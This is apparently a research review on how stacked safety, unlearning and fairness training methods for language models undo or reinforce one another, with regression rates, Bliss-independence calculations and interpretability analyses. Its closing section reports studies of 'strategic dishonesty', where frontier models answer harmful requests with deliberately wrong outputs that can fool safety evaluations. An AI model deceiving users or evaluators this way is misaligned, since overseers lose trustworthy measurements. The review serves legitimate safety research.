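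Kolbeinsson and colleagues also compare how well an intervention works with and without a second one, which comes closer to a test for interaction. Edits deteriorated as compression increased, and unlearning was often harder on a compressed model. Of editing, compression and unlearning, only unlearning is mainly a safety measure. However, another experiment tested safety defences in the same way, in 144 ordered pairs.

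## Safety updates applied one after another

A company may train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and later have to remove someone's personal data from it. The removal can take another round of training, which may weaken the refusals. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 144 ordered pairs of defences. They used two defences for each of three aims: safety (fewer harmful answers), privacy (less memorised text) and fairness (less stereotyping). Each pair combines two different aims, which gives 24 ordered pairs for each of six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

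### What the second update undoes

The safety defences are DPO and a form of adversarial training called CAT, which slightly changes the numbers that represent a harmful prompt and trains the model to stay safe anyway. The privacy defences are the unlearning methods NPO and RMU. The fairness defences are Unbias, which unlearns stereotyped associations, and task-vector editing, which trains a copy of the model to be more biased and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction to the copy's change.

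Meng and colleagues first taught each model facts about fictitious authors, so that the privacy defences had something to remove. The untreated arm is the model after this training but before any defence. They scored safety by the share of 404 prompts that drew a harmful answer, and privacy by how much of the memorised text the model could still predict. They scored fairness by how far the model's rate of choosing stereotyped sentences was from 50%.

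Their main measure is the relative regression rate, the share of the first defence's gain that the second one reverses. Let S₀ be the risk that the first defence targets, measured in the untreated model. S₁ is the same risk after the first defence and S₂ after both. Then

regression rate = (S₂ − S₁)/(S₀ − S₁).

In the smaller Llama model, DPO lowered the rate of harmful answers from 65.35% to 46.70%, and NPO then raised it to 50.95%. NPO reversed 4.25 points of DPO's 18.65-point reduction, so the regression rate is 0.228. A rate of 1 would mean that the second defence reversed the whole reduction, and a negative rate means that it lowered the risk further.

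Meng and colleagues call a pair a conflict if the second defence improves its own target but the regression rate is above zero. Of the 144 pairs, 57 conflict. This threshold is low, and the smallest regression rate among the conflicts is 0.0004. The second defence reversed at least a tenth of the earlier gain in 31 of the 57 conflicts and at least half in 10, but it never reversed all of it. The second defence strengthened the earlier protection in 81 of the 144 pairs.

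Conflicts were most common when a fairness defence came first (30 of 48 pairs), and less common after a safety defence (18) or a privacy defence (9). CAT accounts for much of the damage to fairness. It raised the bias score in all 12 cases where it followed a fairness defence, reversing 19% to 72% of that defence's gain.

Part of the difference between the three aims probably comes from how they are scored. The fairness score gets worse if a model moves away from 50% in either direction, and according to an earlier version of the paper, the strength of the task-vector edit was chosen to give the lowest bias score. Almost any later change to a model tuned this way will make its score worse. For privacy, by contrast, the earlier version reports that NPO cut the smaller Gemma model's score from 98.3% to 3.1%. CAT then more than doubled it to 6.8%, but the regression rate was only 0.04 because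 the original gain was so large.

Each of the 144 results comes from a single training run, and Meng and colleagues caution that their counts describe those runs and don't estimate how often a conflict would recur. The earlier version gives some idea of how much the results can shift. It reported 56 conflicts, almost the same total, but often in different places. The bias score moved in the same direction in both versions for only 16 of the 36 pairs in which a defence other than CAT followed a fairness defence, about what chance would produce. The direction matched for 11 of the 12 pairs in which CAT followed a fairness defence, and for 40 of the 48 pairs that began with a safety defence.

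The most severe conflict in the earlier version came from applying RMU after Unbias in the smaller Qwen model, with a regression rate of 1.11. In the current version, the rate is 0.027. Meng and colleagues changed how they scored harmful answers and memorised text between the versions but kept the same formula for bias, so the fairness results probably changed because of new training runs or different settings. The damage from CAT looks real, but most of the other fairness conflicts need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

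### Comparing the pairs with Bliss independence

The regression rate leaves out one of the four arms, the model that gets only the second defence, so it can't distinguish an interaction between the defences from a side effect of the second. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, applying NPO after DPO gives a regression rate of 0.697, one of the worst in the experiment. But NPO alone raised that model's rate of harmful answers from 56.9% to 80.8%. Since NPO does harm whether or not DPO came first, this regression rate is not evidence that the two defences interact.

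The paper's appendix gives the rate of harmful answers in all four arms, which is enough to apply Bliss independence. Meng and colleagues don't apply it, so the expected rates below are this report's own calculations from their figures. Each is the product of the two single-defence rates divided by the untreated rate.

In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, DPO alone leaves 71.5% of the harmful answers and NPO alone leaves 83.0%. Multiplying these gives an expected 59.3% for the two combined, which would lower the rate of harmful answers from 65.4% to 38.7%. The table compares the expected and observed rates for DPO and NPO in both Llama models.

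| Model | Untreated | DPO alone | NPO alone | Expected for both | DPO, then NPO | NPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.4% | 46.7% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 51.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.5% | 52.9% | 69.0% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 67.2% |

In the smaller model, the pair is synergistic when NPO comes first and antagonistic when DPO comes first. This antagonism is suppression, because DPO alone gives a lower rate than DPO followed by NPO. In the larger model, DPO followed by NPO is synergistic, while NPO followed by DPO is worse than DPO alone. A developer who chose the order by testing the smaller model would therefore have picked the worse order for the larger one.

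These departures from the rule are too large to be explained by how much the prompts fixed by the two defences overlap. In the smaller model, the pair would leave a rate of 46.7% if DPO also fixed every prompt that NPO fixes, and 35.6% if the two fixed entirely different prompts. The observed rates of 51.0% and 25.9% are outside that range. The larger model's observed rates are also outside its range of 51.4% to 52.9%.

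The gaps between the expected and observed rates are 11 to 15 percentage points, with a sampling error of roughly 4 points for 404 prompts. That error doesn't include differences between training runs, which could be larger. The choice of prompts may also bias the results slightly towards antagonism. Meng and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from at least one of the six untreated models, which may inflate the untreated rates and so lower the rates that the formula predicts. The two cases of suppression don't depend on the untreated rate, because they compare the pair with DPO alone.

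The definition of a conflict does not count the suppression in the larger model. When NPO comes first, the regression rate measures only the change in the privacy score, which improved further after DPO (a rate of −0.463). DPO also slightly lowered its own target, the rate of harmful answers, from 69.0% to 67.2%, so the pair counts as compatible. But DPO lowers harmful answers by 17.6 percentage points in the untreated model and by only 1.7 points after NPO, a loss of nine-tenths of its effect. Chloramphenicol similarly weakens penicillin when it is given first.

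A pair can also have a negative regression rate, which indicates improvement, when it is slightly antagonistic under Bliss independence. In the smaller Llama model, CAT alone lowered the rate of harmful answers to 29.5%, and NPO then lowered it to 25.9%, for a regression rate of −0.101. Bliss independence predicts 24.5%, so NPO lowered the rate slightly less than predicted. But the gap of 1.4 points is about six prompts, and some overlap between the prompts that CAT and NPO fix would explain it, so this pair is best treated as not interacting.

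NPO was used to make the models forget fictitious authors, but it also affected their harmful answers. This may be because unlearning can disturb a model more widely than intended, and a model whose answers become vague or garbled would look safer. Meng and colleagues checked for general damage with the MMLU exam and found that most pairs stayed close to the untreated score, but a multiple-choice exam can't rule out worse written answers.

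### Moving the activations back

Meng and colleagues suspect that a later defence can reverse an internal model change that the earlier protection depends on. They studied this in 11 of the 144 cases. These include cases where the later defence weakened, preserved or strengthened the earlier protection, and two pairs of defences that appear in both orders.

The method starts by finding a direction in the untreated model's activations that corresponds to a risk, as researchers do for steering. It compares harmful requests with harmless ones for safety, memorised answers with altered versions for privacy, and stereotyped sentences with sentences that contradict the stereotype for fairness. Let u be the resulting direction in a given layer, scaled to length 1.

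Not every such direction affects what the model does. To test a direction u, they push the activations a short way along u and a short way in the opposite direction, and keep u only if the risk is higher after the first push than after the second. Generating full answers for every test would be slow, so they estimate the risk from the model's probabilities. For safety, they compare the probability that the model begins its answer by complying to the probability that it begins by refusing.

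They then check whether the first defence relies on this direction. Let h₀ be the activations for a prompt before the defence and h₁ the activations after it. While the defended model is running, they restore only the part along u to its old value:

h₁ → h₁ − u(u·(h₁ − h₀)).

Everything orthogonal to u stays as it was after the defence. If the risk rises, the protection depended at least partly on the change along u.

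The last step is to see what the second defence does to that change. With h₂ for the activations after both defences, the two movements along u are

s₁ = u·(h₁ − h₀) and s₂ = u·(h₂ − h₁).

The defences are compatible in this direction if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and opposed if the signs differ. Suppose refusal training moves the activations for harmful requests from 8 to 5 along u, and unlearning then moves them from 5 to 7. Then s₁ is −3 and s₂ is +2, so unlearning has reversed two-thirds of a change that refusal depends on.

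In some of the conflicts, the later defence moved the activations back along a direction that supported the earlier protection. Because this didn't happen in every conflict, Meng and colleagues present it as one of several possible causes. Comparing s₁ with s₂ also shows only that the reversal and the loss of protection occurred together.

The earlier version of the paper looked for the same kind of reversal in the weights, where it is cheap enough to measure in all 144 pairs. If t₁ is the change in the weights from the first defence and t₂ the change from the second, its score is

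t₂·t₁/|t₁|,

which is negative when the second defence moves the weights back. In the smaller Llama model the score was −0.69 for RMU after DPO, a severe conflict in that version, and −0.09 for the same defences in the opposite order. Across all the pairs, the score had a rank correlation of −0.51 with the regression rate. Reversing the weight changes therefore tended to go with losing protection, but most of the variation had other causes.

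To look for conflicts before two defences are combined, the earlier version trained a separate copy of the model with each defence and measured the angle between the main changes in their activations. For DPO and RMU, the cosine of this angle was 0.25 in layer 3, where the changes partly agreed, and −0.10 in layer 7, where they slightly opposed each other. The angle can't by itself explain why order matters, because it is the same whichever defence comes first. The earlier version's explanation is that both defences relied on layers 6 and 7 when DPO came first, but on layers 5 and 6 when RMU came first.

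### Protecting the first defence

If the reversal causes the loss of protection, preventing the reversal should preserve the protection. Meng and colleagues therefore added a penalty, which they call conflict-triggered directional retention, to the training of the second defence. The penalty applies when training moves the activations back along a direction that supports the first defence. It does not apply to movement in other directions, so the second defence can still serve its purpose.

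They tried this on six conflicts from the 11 cases. The penalty reduced the loss of earlier protection, and the second defence still improved its own target. This supports the proposed cause more directly than the measurements of s₁ and s₂, because they changed the training itself. But Meng and colleagues had already analysed these conflicts, and the penalty may help less where the protection is lost in some other way.

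The earlier version used a cruder remedy, freezing one layer's weights while training the second defence. In the smaller Llama model, applying RMU after DPO had raised the rate of harmful answers from 53.0% to 66.3%. With layer 7 frozen, the rate was 51.0%, and RMU removed the memorised text just as well. Freezing a layer helped less when CAT followed Unbias in the smaller Gemma model, where the bias score had risen from 3.0% to 8.1% and fell only to 6.6% with freezing. The largest improvement was in the smaller Qwen model, where freezing cut the bias score after Unbias and RMU from 29.9% to 5.4%. The conflict between those two defences had almost disappeared in the current version, so the frozen layer may have corrected an unusual training run.

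Another approach changes each training step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the loss of general ability during safety training, often called the alignment tax. It collects gradients from a small set of general tasks and finds the few directions that matter most for them. If the columns of a matrix U are those directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another, the method replaces each safety gradient g with

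g − UUᵀg.

This removes the part of the step that would change performance on the general tasks. The method improved the balance between safety and usefulness for training on example answers, DPO, and one followed by the other. In principle, the same calculation could protect an earlier defence if the gradients came from that defence's data. But the guarantee holds only for small steps, and Sweeney's formula for the effect of order was already much less accurate after 20 of them.

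### When safety training survives

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a general property of further training. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that agents that use tools kept most of their safety, although Plaut had expected it to weaken.

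The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, one Qwen model guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's existing order. Afterwards it asked for the correct dose. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

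Plaut applied DPO to four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using half the tasks for training and half for testing. Some copies were trained for safety, some for helpfulness, and some for one and then the other, in both orders. Each combination was run with three random splits of the tasks and two judges. A model trained on one judge's scores was tested by the other, so it couldn't do well just by fitting the first judge's biases.

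The measure of persistence compares safety training followed by helpfulness training (S,H) with each kind of training alone:

persistence of safety = [safety(S,H) − safety(H)]/[safety(S) − safety(H)].

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had received only helpfulness training. Persistence averaged 0.84 at both training strengths, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.90 at the higher strength and 0.76 to 0.94 at the lower. When safety training came second, the persistence of helpfulness averaged 0.11 and 0.04, so safety training appeared to erase the earlier gains in helpfulness.

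Plaut's appendix gives the scores for every arm, including the untreated models. The table shows each arm's score averaged over the four models and both judges at the higher training strength.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
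| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

The low persistence of helpfulness mostly reflects a side effect of safety training, which on its own lowered helpfulness from 2.22 to 1.48. It doesn't show that safety training erased a gain, because helpfulness training alone did not make the models more helpful on average than the untreated models.

The persistence of safety is also less impressive than it seems, because a weak intervention is unlikely to undo a strong one. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but hasn't ruled it out. The averages make ineffectiveness more plausible, although the training did raise helpfulness slightly, from 1.48 to 1.62, in models that had already become safer.

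These results even include some suppression. Helpfulness training alone made the models slightly safer, but adding it after safety training lowered the safety score from 2.39 to 2.24. The loss is small and depends on the judge. Scores fell from 2.25 to 1.94 for models tested by GPT-5 mini but stayed at about 2.5 for those tested by a Qwen model. The two groups also learned from different judges' scores, so the disagreement may come from either the training or the testing.

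Plaut's results therefore don't contradict those of Meng and colleagues. In both experiments, the effect of a later round of training on earlier safety depends on the methods and the model. Plaut's averages are more reliable because they come from repeated runs, but Plaut tested only DPO on a single set of tasks, and used LoRA instead of training the whole model.

Training for safety and helpfulness at the same time didn't remove the trade-off between them. Across all the training arrangements, models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness, and a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation. The tasks themselves allow a model to do well on both, as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did, and it supplied some of the training examples. The combined training used only 2,093 or 3,580 comparisons, depending on the judge, while training for each single aim used more than 10,000.

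Plaut suggests that safety survived because there are several ways to be helpful, and a model that has already learned to be careful may learn one of the safer ones. For example, an agent that gathers information before acting can score highly on both safety and helpfulness. Plaut did not examine the models' internals to test this idea.

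## Why changing one behaviour changes another

The unlearning method NPO, used on its own, made one small Gemma model give more harmful answers. A developer who combines several interventions gets the side effects of each, whether or not the interventions interact. Researchers have traced such effects to neurons that influence two behaviours, to overlapping patterns of activation, and to training rewards that favour some answers over others.

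### Neurons that influence two risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, tested 32 models for side effects of defences. They trained 18 of the models by applying six defences to each of two Llama models and one Gemma model. Other developers had trained and released the remaining 14. They ran six tests on each model for risks that its defence was not meant to reduce, such as privacy tests for a fairness defence. They set aside 26 of the 192 results because the risk was so low that a tiny change would look large as a percentage. Of the other 166, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The risk rose in 83 and fell in 45.

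Chance can't explain the total, since a 5% significance threshold would produce only about eight such results if no defence had side effects. But the five repeats behind each result varied only the random choices a model makes as it writes an answer. They didn't repeat the training, so training a model again with the same defence might produce different side effects.

Meng and colleagues call it a "conflict" when a defence raises a risk it doesn't target, and a "synergy" when it lowers one. These words don't have their pharmacological meanings here, because each comparison is only between the model before a defence and the model after it, with no baseline for how interventions would combine if they didn't interact. Similarly, a blood pressure drug that also prevents migraines has a useful side effect, but that doesn't make it synergistic.

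The direction of the side effects depended on the defence and the model. Among the 18 models trained for the study, fairness defences raised other risks more often than they lowered them (22 cases against 8), while safety defences lowered them more often (17 cases against 9). NPO raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse by 35%, but lowered it by 12% in a larger Llama model and by 16% in the Gemma model. *Defenses at Odds*, a later paper also led by Meng, found nearly the reverse, with NPO lowering the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3.2-1B and raising it in a small Gemma model. Part of the disagreement may arise because the first paper counts failures to refuse and the second counts harmful answers. A model that gives vague or garbled answers fails to refuse, but it may not give any harmful help.

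Any training can disturb a model, so Meng and colleagues added a control in four cases where a defence had raised a risk. They trained the original model on school maths problems, with the same number of steps and learning rate as the defence. The risk fell in two cases and rose by 10% and 20% in the other two, compared with 36% and 56% after the defence. General disturbance therefore accounts for at most about a third of any of the four increases.

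The researchers looked for a cause by studying seven side effects at the level of single neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a model computes partway through each layer, and Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 of them. The researchers ranked the neurons by their influence on a word that signals the risk, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request. They made one list for the risk the defence targets and another for the risk that changed, keeping the top 0.3–2.2% of each. They then raised and lowered the activation of each neuron that appeared on both lists. In each case, between 30 and 185 neurons had opposite effects on the two risks, so a change in activation that lowered one risk raised the other. Other neurons moved both risks in the same direction.

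The last step restored some of these neurons to their old activations while the defended model ran. In Llama-3.2-1B, NPO had raised the average probability of "Sure" from 23.8% to 30.9%. Restoring the 83 neurons with opposite effects lowered it to 24.1%, reversing 95% of the increase. Restoring 83 similar neurons chosen at random from the same layers reversed none of it. Across the five cases where a risk had risen, restoring the neurons with opposite effects reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase.

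On this account, a defence should raise a second risk if it mostly changes neurons that move the two risks in opposite directions, and lower it if it mostly changes neurons that move them together. The measurements fit this account. In the four clear cases of a rise, the opposite-direction neurons had changed 1.14 to 2.19 times as much as the others, and in the two cases of a fall, the neurons that move both risks together had changed slightly more. But the researchers found both kinds of neuron in all seven cases and could tell which kind had changed more only after applying the defence, so the account explains side effects better than it predicts them.

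Meng and colleagues tested a possible remedy by training five of the defences again with the weights of the opposite-effect neurons frozen. NPO had raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B did not refuse from 37% to 50%. With 83 neurons frozen, the share rose only to 42%. Across the five cases, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk (a figure above 100% means the risk ended lower than it began), and each defence still met its original target. One of these results means little, because the risk had risen only from 59.0% to 59.9%. The experiment did not include a comparison run with randomly chosen neurons frozen, so some of the improvement may come from training the defence a second time.

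### Behaviours as overlapping planes

A behaviour may depend on a pattern across thousands of neurons, in which no single neuron matters much. Steering treats such a pattern as one direction in the model's activations. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses two directions for each behaviour, which together define a plane, or two-dimensional subspace.

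The researchers' main experiment covered five kinds of request that a model might refuse, including sexual content, copyright violations and deception. They presented each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each kind of request, the two directions in which these differences varied most defined a plane. Before comparing planes, the researchers removed the two directions that best tracked whether a model refused or complied, since these could make every kind of refusal look alike.

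The overlap between two planes A and B is

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂)/2.

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between a line in one plane and a line in the other, and θ₂ is the angle between the lines perpendicular to those two within each plane. An overlap of 1 means the planes are identical, and 0 means every line in one is at right angles to every line in the other. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5.

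To see what a plane does, Sharma and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that lies in it:

h → h − BBᵀh,

where the columns of B are two directions of length 1, at right angles, that span the plane. They then measured how far this shifted the model's choice on each kind of request, using the margin ln P(refuse) − ln P(comply). A shift of 4 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55.

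| Model | Average overlap | Shift for the same kind of request | Average shift for other kinds | Correlation of overlap with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.21 |

Deleting the plane for one kind of request affected the other kinds almost as much. Deleting a random plane shifted the margin by an average of at most 0.025, so the effect depends on which two directions are removed.

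Overlap only weakly predicts the size of a side effect. It accounts for about 18% of the variation in Llama, where the correlation is strongest, and about 3% in Gemma. Gemma also has the least overlap of the three models and the largest side effects. Overlap also can't explain why side effects are asymmetric, because the overlap of A with B is the same as that of B with A. In Gemma, deleting the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but deleting the plane for either sexual or harmful requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones.

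Sharma and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the angle between a behaviour's plane and the directions that track the choice to refuse. If the angle is small, deleting the plane disturbs that choice, which affects many kinds of request. Large side effects occurred mainly when the planes overlapped and the deleted one also lay close to these directions. The pattern is weak in Mistral. For models with 24 to 70 billion weights, the paper's main text describes broadly similar results, but its appendix reports the opposite pattern in several models, with larger angles accompanying larger side effects.

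Part of the spillover follows from the experiment's design. The deleted planes still contained whatever they shared with the refuse-or-comply directions, and the experiment scored every kind of request by whether the model refused or complied. The five behaviours are also all kinds of refusal. A separate experiment compared sycophancy on five topics, such as geography and maths, but no experiment tested whether deleting a refusal plane makes a model more sycophantic. The results are therefore evidence that a developer can't easily change one kind of refusal without changing others, but weaker evidence that refusal is tied to other traits, such as honesty.

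A narrower intervention had less effect on other kinds of request, but also less effect on the intended kind. In one layer of Gemma, deleting a single direction shifted the intended kind by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. Deleting two directions shifted them by 4.3 and 3.8, and deleting three shifted them by 4.2 and 5.1.

### Correcting a steering direction for overlap

When the intervention is steering, a developer can compensate for overlap with a little algebra. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered models towards four values in answers about climate change, such as factual accuracy and social justice. Let dᵢ be the steering direction for value i, scaled to length 1. Steering towards value 1 also moves the activations along d₂, by the fraction

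G₁₂ = d₁·d₂.

If G₁₂ is 0.7, then 70% of the push leaks into the second value. To prevent this, the developer subtracts some of d₂. In this example, adding 1.96 times d₁ and subtracting 1.37 times d₂ moves the activations by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along d₁ and by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along d₂. For any number of values, the steering strengths are

α = G⁻¹w,

where w lists the desired movement along each direction and G is the table of all the products dᵢ·dⱼ.

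The correction is exact for the activations, but its effect on the answers was less exact. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one that emphasised a given value more, so a win rate of 50% means no change. Without the correction, steered answers from a small Llama model won 55.2% of comparisons on the intended value and 49.4% on the others. With it, they won 56.8% and 42.9%. Pan and colleagues measure success by the gap between these figures, which rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from pushing the other values below their normal level, although they had hardly changed on average before the correction.

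How much the directions overlap also depends on how researchers find them. In one Llama model, directions computed by comparing activations with and without a prompt that emphasises the value had overlaps of 0.70 to 0.85, while directions from classifiers trained to detect the same values had overlaps below 0.20. Yet in the small Llama model, uncorrected steering did no better with the classifier directions than with the prompt-based ones (a gap of 5.8 points), so low overlap did not by itself make steering more specific.

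The correction also improved the gap in a larger Llama model and a Qwen model, but only by 2 to 5 points. With another method of finding directions, steering towards social justice raised the other values more than it raised social justice, even after the correction. Asking the small Llama model to emphasise a value gave a gap of 16.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from corrected steering, and combining the request with corrected steering gave 27.7. The experiments changed what answers emphasise and did not involve safety training.

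### When training rewards several things at once

Side effects can also arise from the answers that training rewards. Developers often score each answer on several objectives, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, combine the scores into a weighted sum, and train the model to raise that sum. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what happens to each objective. In an idealised training step, the model multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(ηs), where s is the answer's combined score and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a small step, the average reward on objective m changes by approximately

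Δr_m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s),

where the covariance is taken over the model's own answers to each question and then averaged over questions. It is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on objective m, and negative if they tend to do badly. Training therefore improves an objective only if the answers it favours overall are also the better ones by that measure.

Suppose a model has two ways of answering a maths question. Sixty per cent of the time it gives a long, untidy answer that is correct, and 40% of the time a short, clear answer that is wrong. Accuracy, brevity and clarity each earn 1 point and have equal weight, so the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

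0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.08.

With a step size of 0.5, the rule predicts that accuracy will fall by 4 percentage points, from 60% to 56%, and the exact result is 55.9%. If accuracy instead has a weight of 0.6 and the other objectives 0.2 each, the correct answer scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The covariance becomes +0.048, so accuracy rises.

Training can also change traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe this change. If each answer has a fixed trait score, the change in the average score in one training step exactly equals the covariance between an answer's score and the factor by which training multiplies its probability. If a model's more cautious answers are also vaguer, rewarding caution will make its answers vaguer.

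Lu and Jiang trained three small models on maths problems with nine existing ways of weighting the objectives and one of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3. Lu and Jiang offer a second theorem to explain why models differ, but it depends on quantities that take too much compute to calculate for large models.

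They also trained one Qwen2.5 model on each objective separately, which provides some of the arms needed to test for interaction. Accuracy rose from 2% to 53.5% after training on accuracy alone, but only to 35.9% after training on all three objectives, so the combination is suppressive on this measure. Accuracy also received a smaller dose in the joint training, where it had only a third of the total weight. That could explain slower learning, but not why accuracy reached about 50% in the joint training and then fell, as the model's answers shrank to about a fifth of the length they reached with accuracy training alone.

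The covariance rule did not predict that fall. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score was positive on average, and almost no training questions had a negative one. The rule failed in the same way on news summaries, where the model's measured coverage of the reference summary fell from 24% to 5%. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule describes only a single step, but a training run is a series of steps, so this can't fully explain the failure. The rule also treats the answers to each question as if they could be adjusted separately, whereas in a real model a change made for one question alters the answers to others.

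Their remedy, COVER, tracks a running average c of each objective's covariance with a quantity closely related to the combined score. If c is below a chosen target c*, COVER raises that objective's weight λ:

ln λ → ln λ + k·(c* − c),

where k sets the speed of the adjustment. If c is at or above the target, the weight stays the same, and COVER never lowers it. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 35.8% with equal weights to 43.5%, and the fall from the peak shrank from 14.9 to 10.1 points. The model's answers became less concise in exchange.

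A target within the covariance's usual range didn't help. The gains came from targets so high that the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total. On this test, COVER is hard to distinguish from a schedule that steadily increases that weight. It also slowed a decline in a programming task but did not prevent the collapse in the news summaries. The experiments hardly tested safety, because the one dataset with a harmlessness score used a classifier for toxic language, and the model scored 0.999 before training.

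### Where the explanations disagree

The covariance rule gives the most specific prediction. A developer can sample answers from the untreated model, score them for the trained behaviour and another behaviour, and use the scores to predict the direction and initial size of the side effect. The overlap formula can't predict the direction, because squaring the cosines removes their sign. A developer can identify the neurons with opposite effects in advance, but has to train the model to find out whether the defence will change them.

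These explanations also differ on whether the effects are symmetric. Covariance is the same in both directions, so the rule predicts that a small step of training on A will change B by as much as an equal step on B changes A, if both use the same questions. This symmetry can quickly disappear, as it did in the maths experiment. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 3% to 89%. Training on clarity alone first raised accuracy from 2% to about 48%, probably because both rewards require a final answer in a marked box, but accuracy then fell to 13%.

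Two behaviours that share neurons or have overlapping planes can still affect each other unequally. In the larger Llama model, Meng and colleagues found that a fairness defence raised the privacy risk by about 20%, while a privacy defence raised the fairness risk by less than 2%. Both cases appear to involve the same 82 opposite-effect neurons, since these were identified in the untreated model. As with the planes, knowing what the two behaviours shared was not enough to predict the size of the side effect.

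*Defenses at Odds* attributes conflicts between successive defences to the second defence moving the activations back. This doesn't explain every kind of interference either. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the gradients of their objectives during joint training. The gradients were rarely opposed and became nearly perpendicular as training went on, even in models whose accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only for opposed gradients would have missed the interference.

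The covariance among a model's answers to harmful requests can't predict how refusal training on those requests will affect its answers to questions that were never in the training data. Such training may change how the model answers medical questions, for example, possibly because both kinds of question involve shared neurons or overlapping planes. For the same reason, the covariance rule can't fully predict whether refusal training makes a model less honest, since the requests that teach a model to refuse are usually not the ones that test whether it tells the truth.

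## Does harmlessness training make models less honest?

Harmlessness training seems to make models slightly less honest about sensitive subjects, although preference optimisation on ordinary data may reduce honesty more. A study can test for this side effect by comparing models with and without harmlessness training. To test whether harmlessness training also weakens the effect of honesty training, it needs four arms, with neither kind of training, each kind alone, and both together. Most studies of honesty lack at least one of these arms.

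### How a false answer can satisfy both aims

Suppose a user asks for a poison recipe, and a grader gives one point for an answer that looks helpful and one for an answer that can't cause harm. A correct recipe earns only the first point, and a refusal earns only the second. A recipe that looks right but doesn't work earns both, unless the grader notices that it is false. Since training makes high-scoring answers more likely, it could teach a model to give false answers.

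*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a model that puts harmlessness before honesty may deliberately misinform people or leave out important details. The two aims conflict only when the truth could do harm, so this gives a model no reason to lie about geography, for example. It might still do so if a habit learned on dangerous questions spread to other subjects.

### Strategic dishonesty

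Some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or useless in practice. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) call this "strategic dishonesty" in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*.

According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises conference papers, the researchers' main test was to give more than 80 models harmful requests and tell them they couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. Each model saw examples of a false answer, a refusal and real compliance, then had to choose which aim to give up and answer accordingly. Many leading models chose to give up honesty. xAI's Grok-3 rarely did, but Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did.

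These choices don't measure how often a model would deceive someone who simply asked a harmful question. The test presents lying as one of three acceptable options and shows how to do it, which may make a model more likely to lie than usual.

It is also hard to prove that a model gave a false answer on purpose. Few people can check a chemical recipe, and a wrong one may only mean that the model doesn't know chemistry. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used maths problems with known answers. EvilMath gives the problems a harmful theme, while UnicornMath gives problems with the same structure a harmless one. If a model solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong, a lack of maths ability probably doesn't explain the error.

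They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Steering along the probe's direction raised the share of these suspicious wrong answers on EvilMath from about 52% to 96%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 5%. Steering would be unlikely to change the rate of ordinary arithmetic mistakes this much.

Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause for the models' preference for dishonesty. According to Paper Notes, they tested preference training, the ability to reason before answering and a general tendency to lie as explanations, and none explained it. More capable models wrote more convincing false answers but weren't clearly more likely to write them (a correlation of 0.21 across 41 models, p = 0.18).

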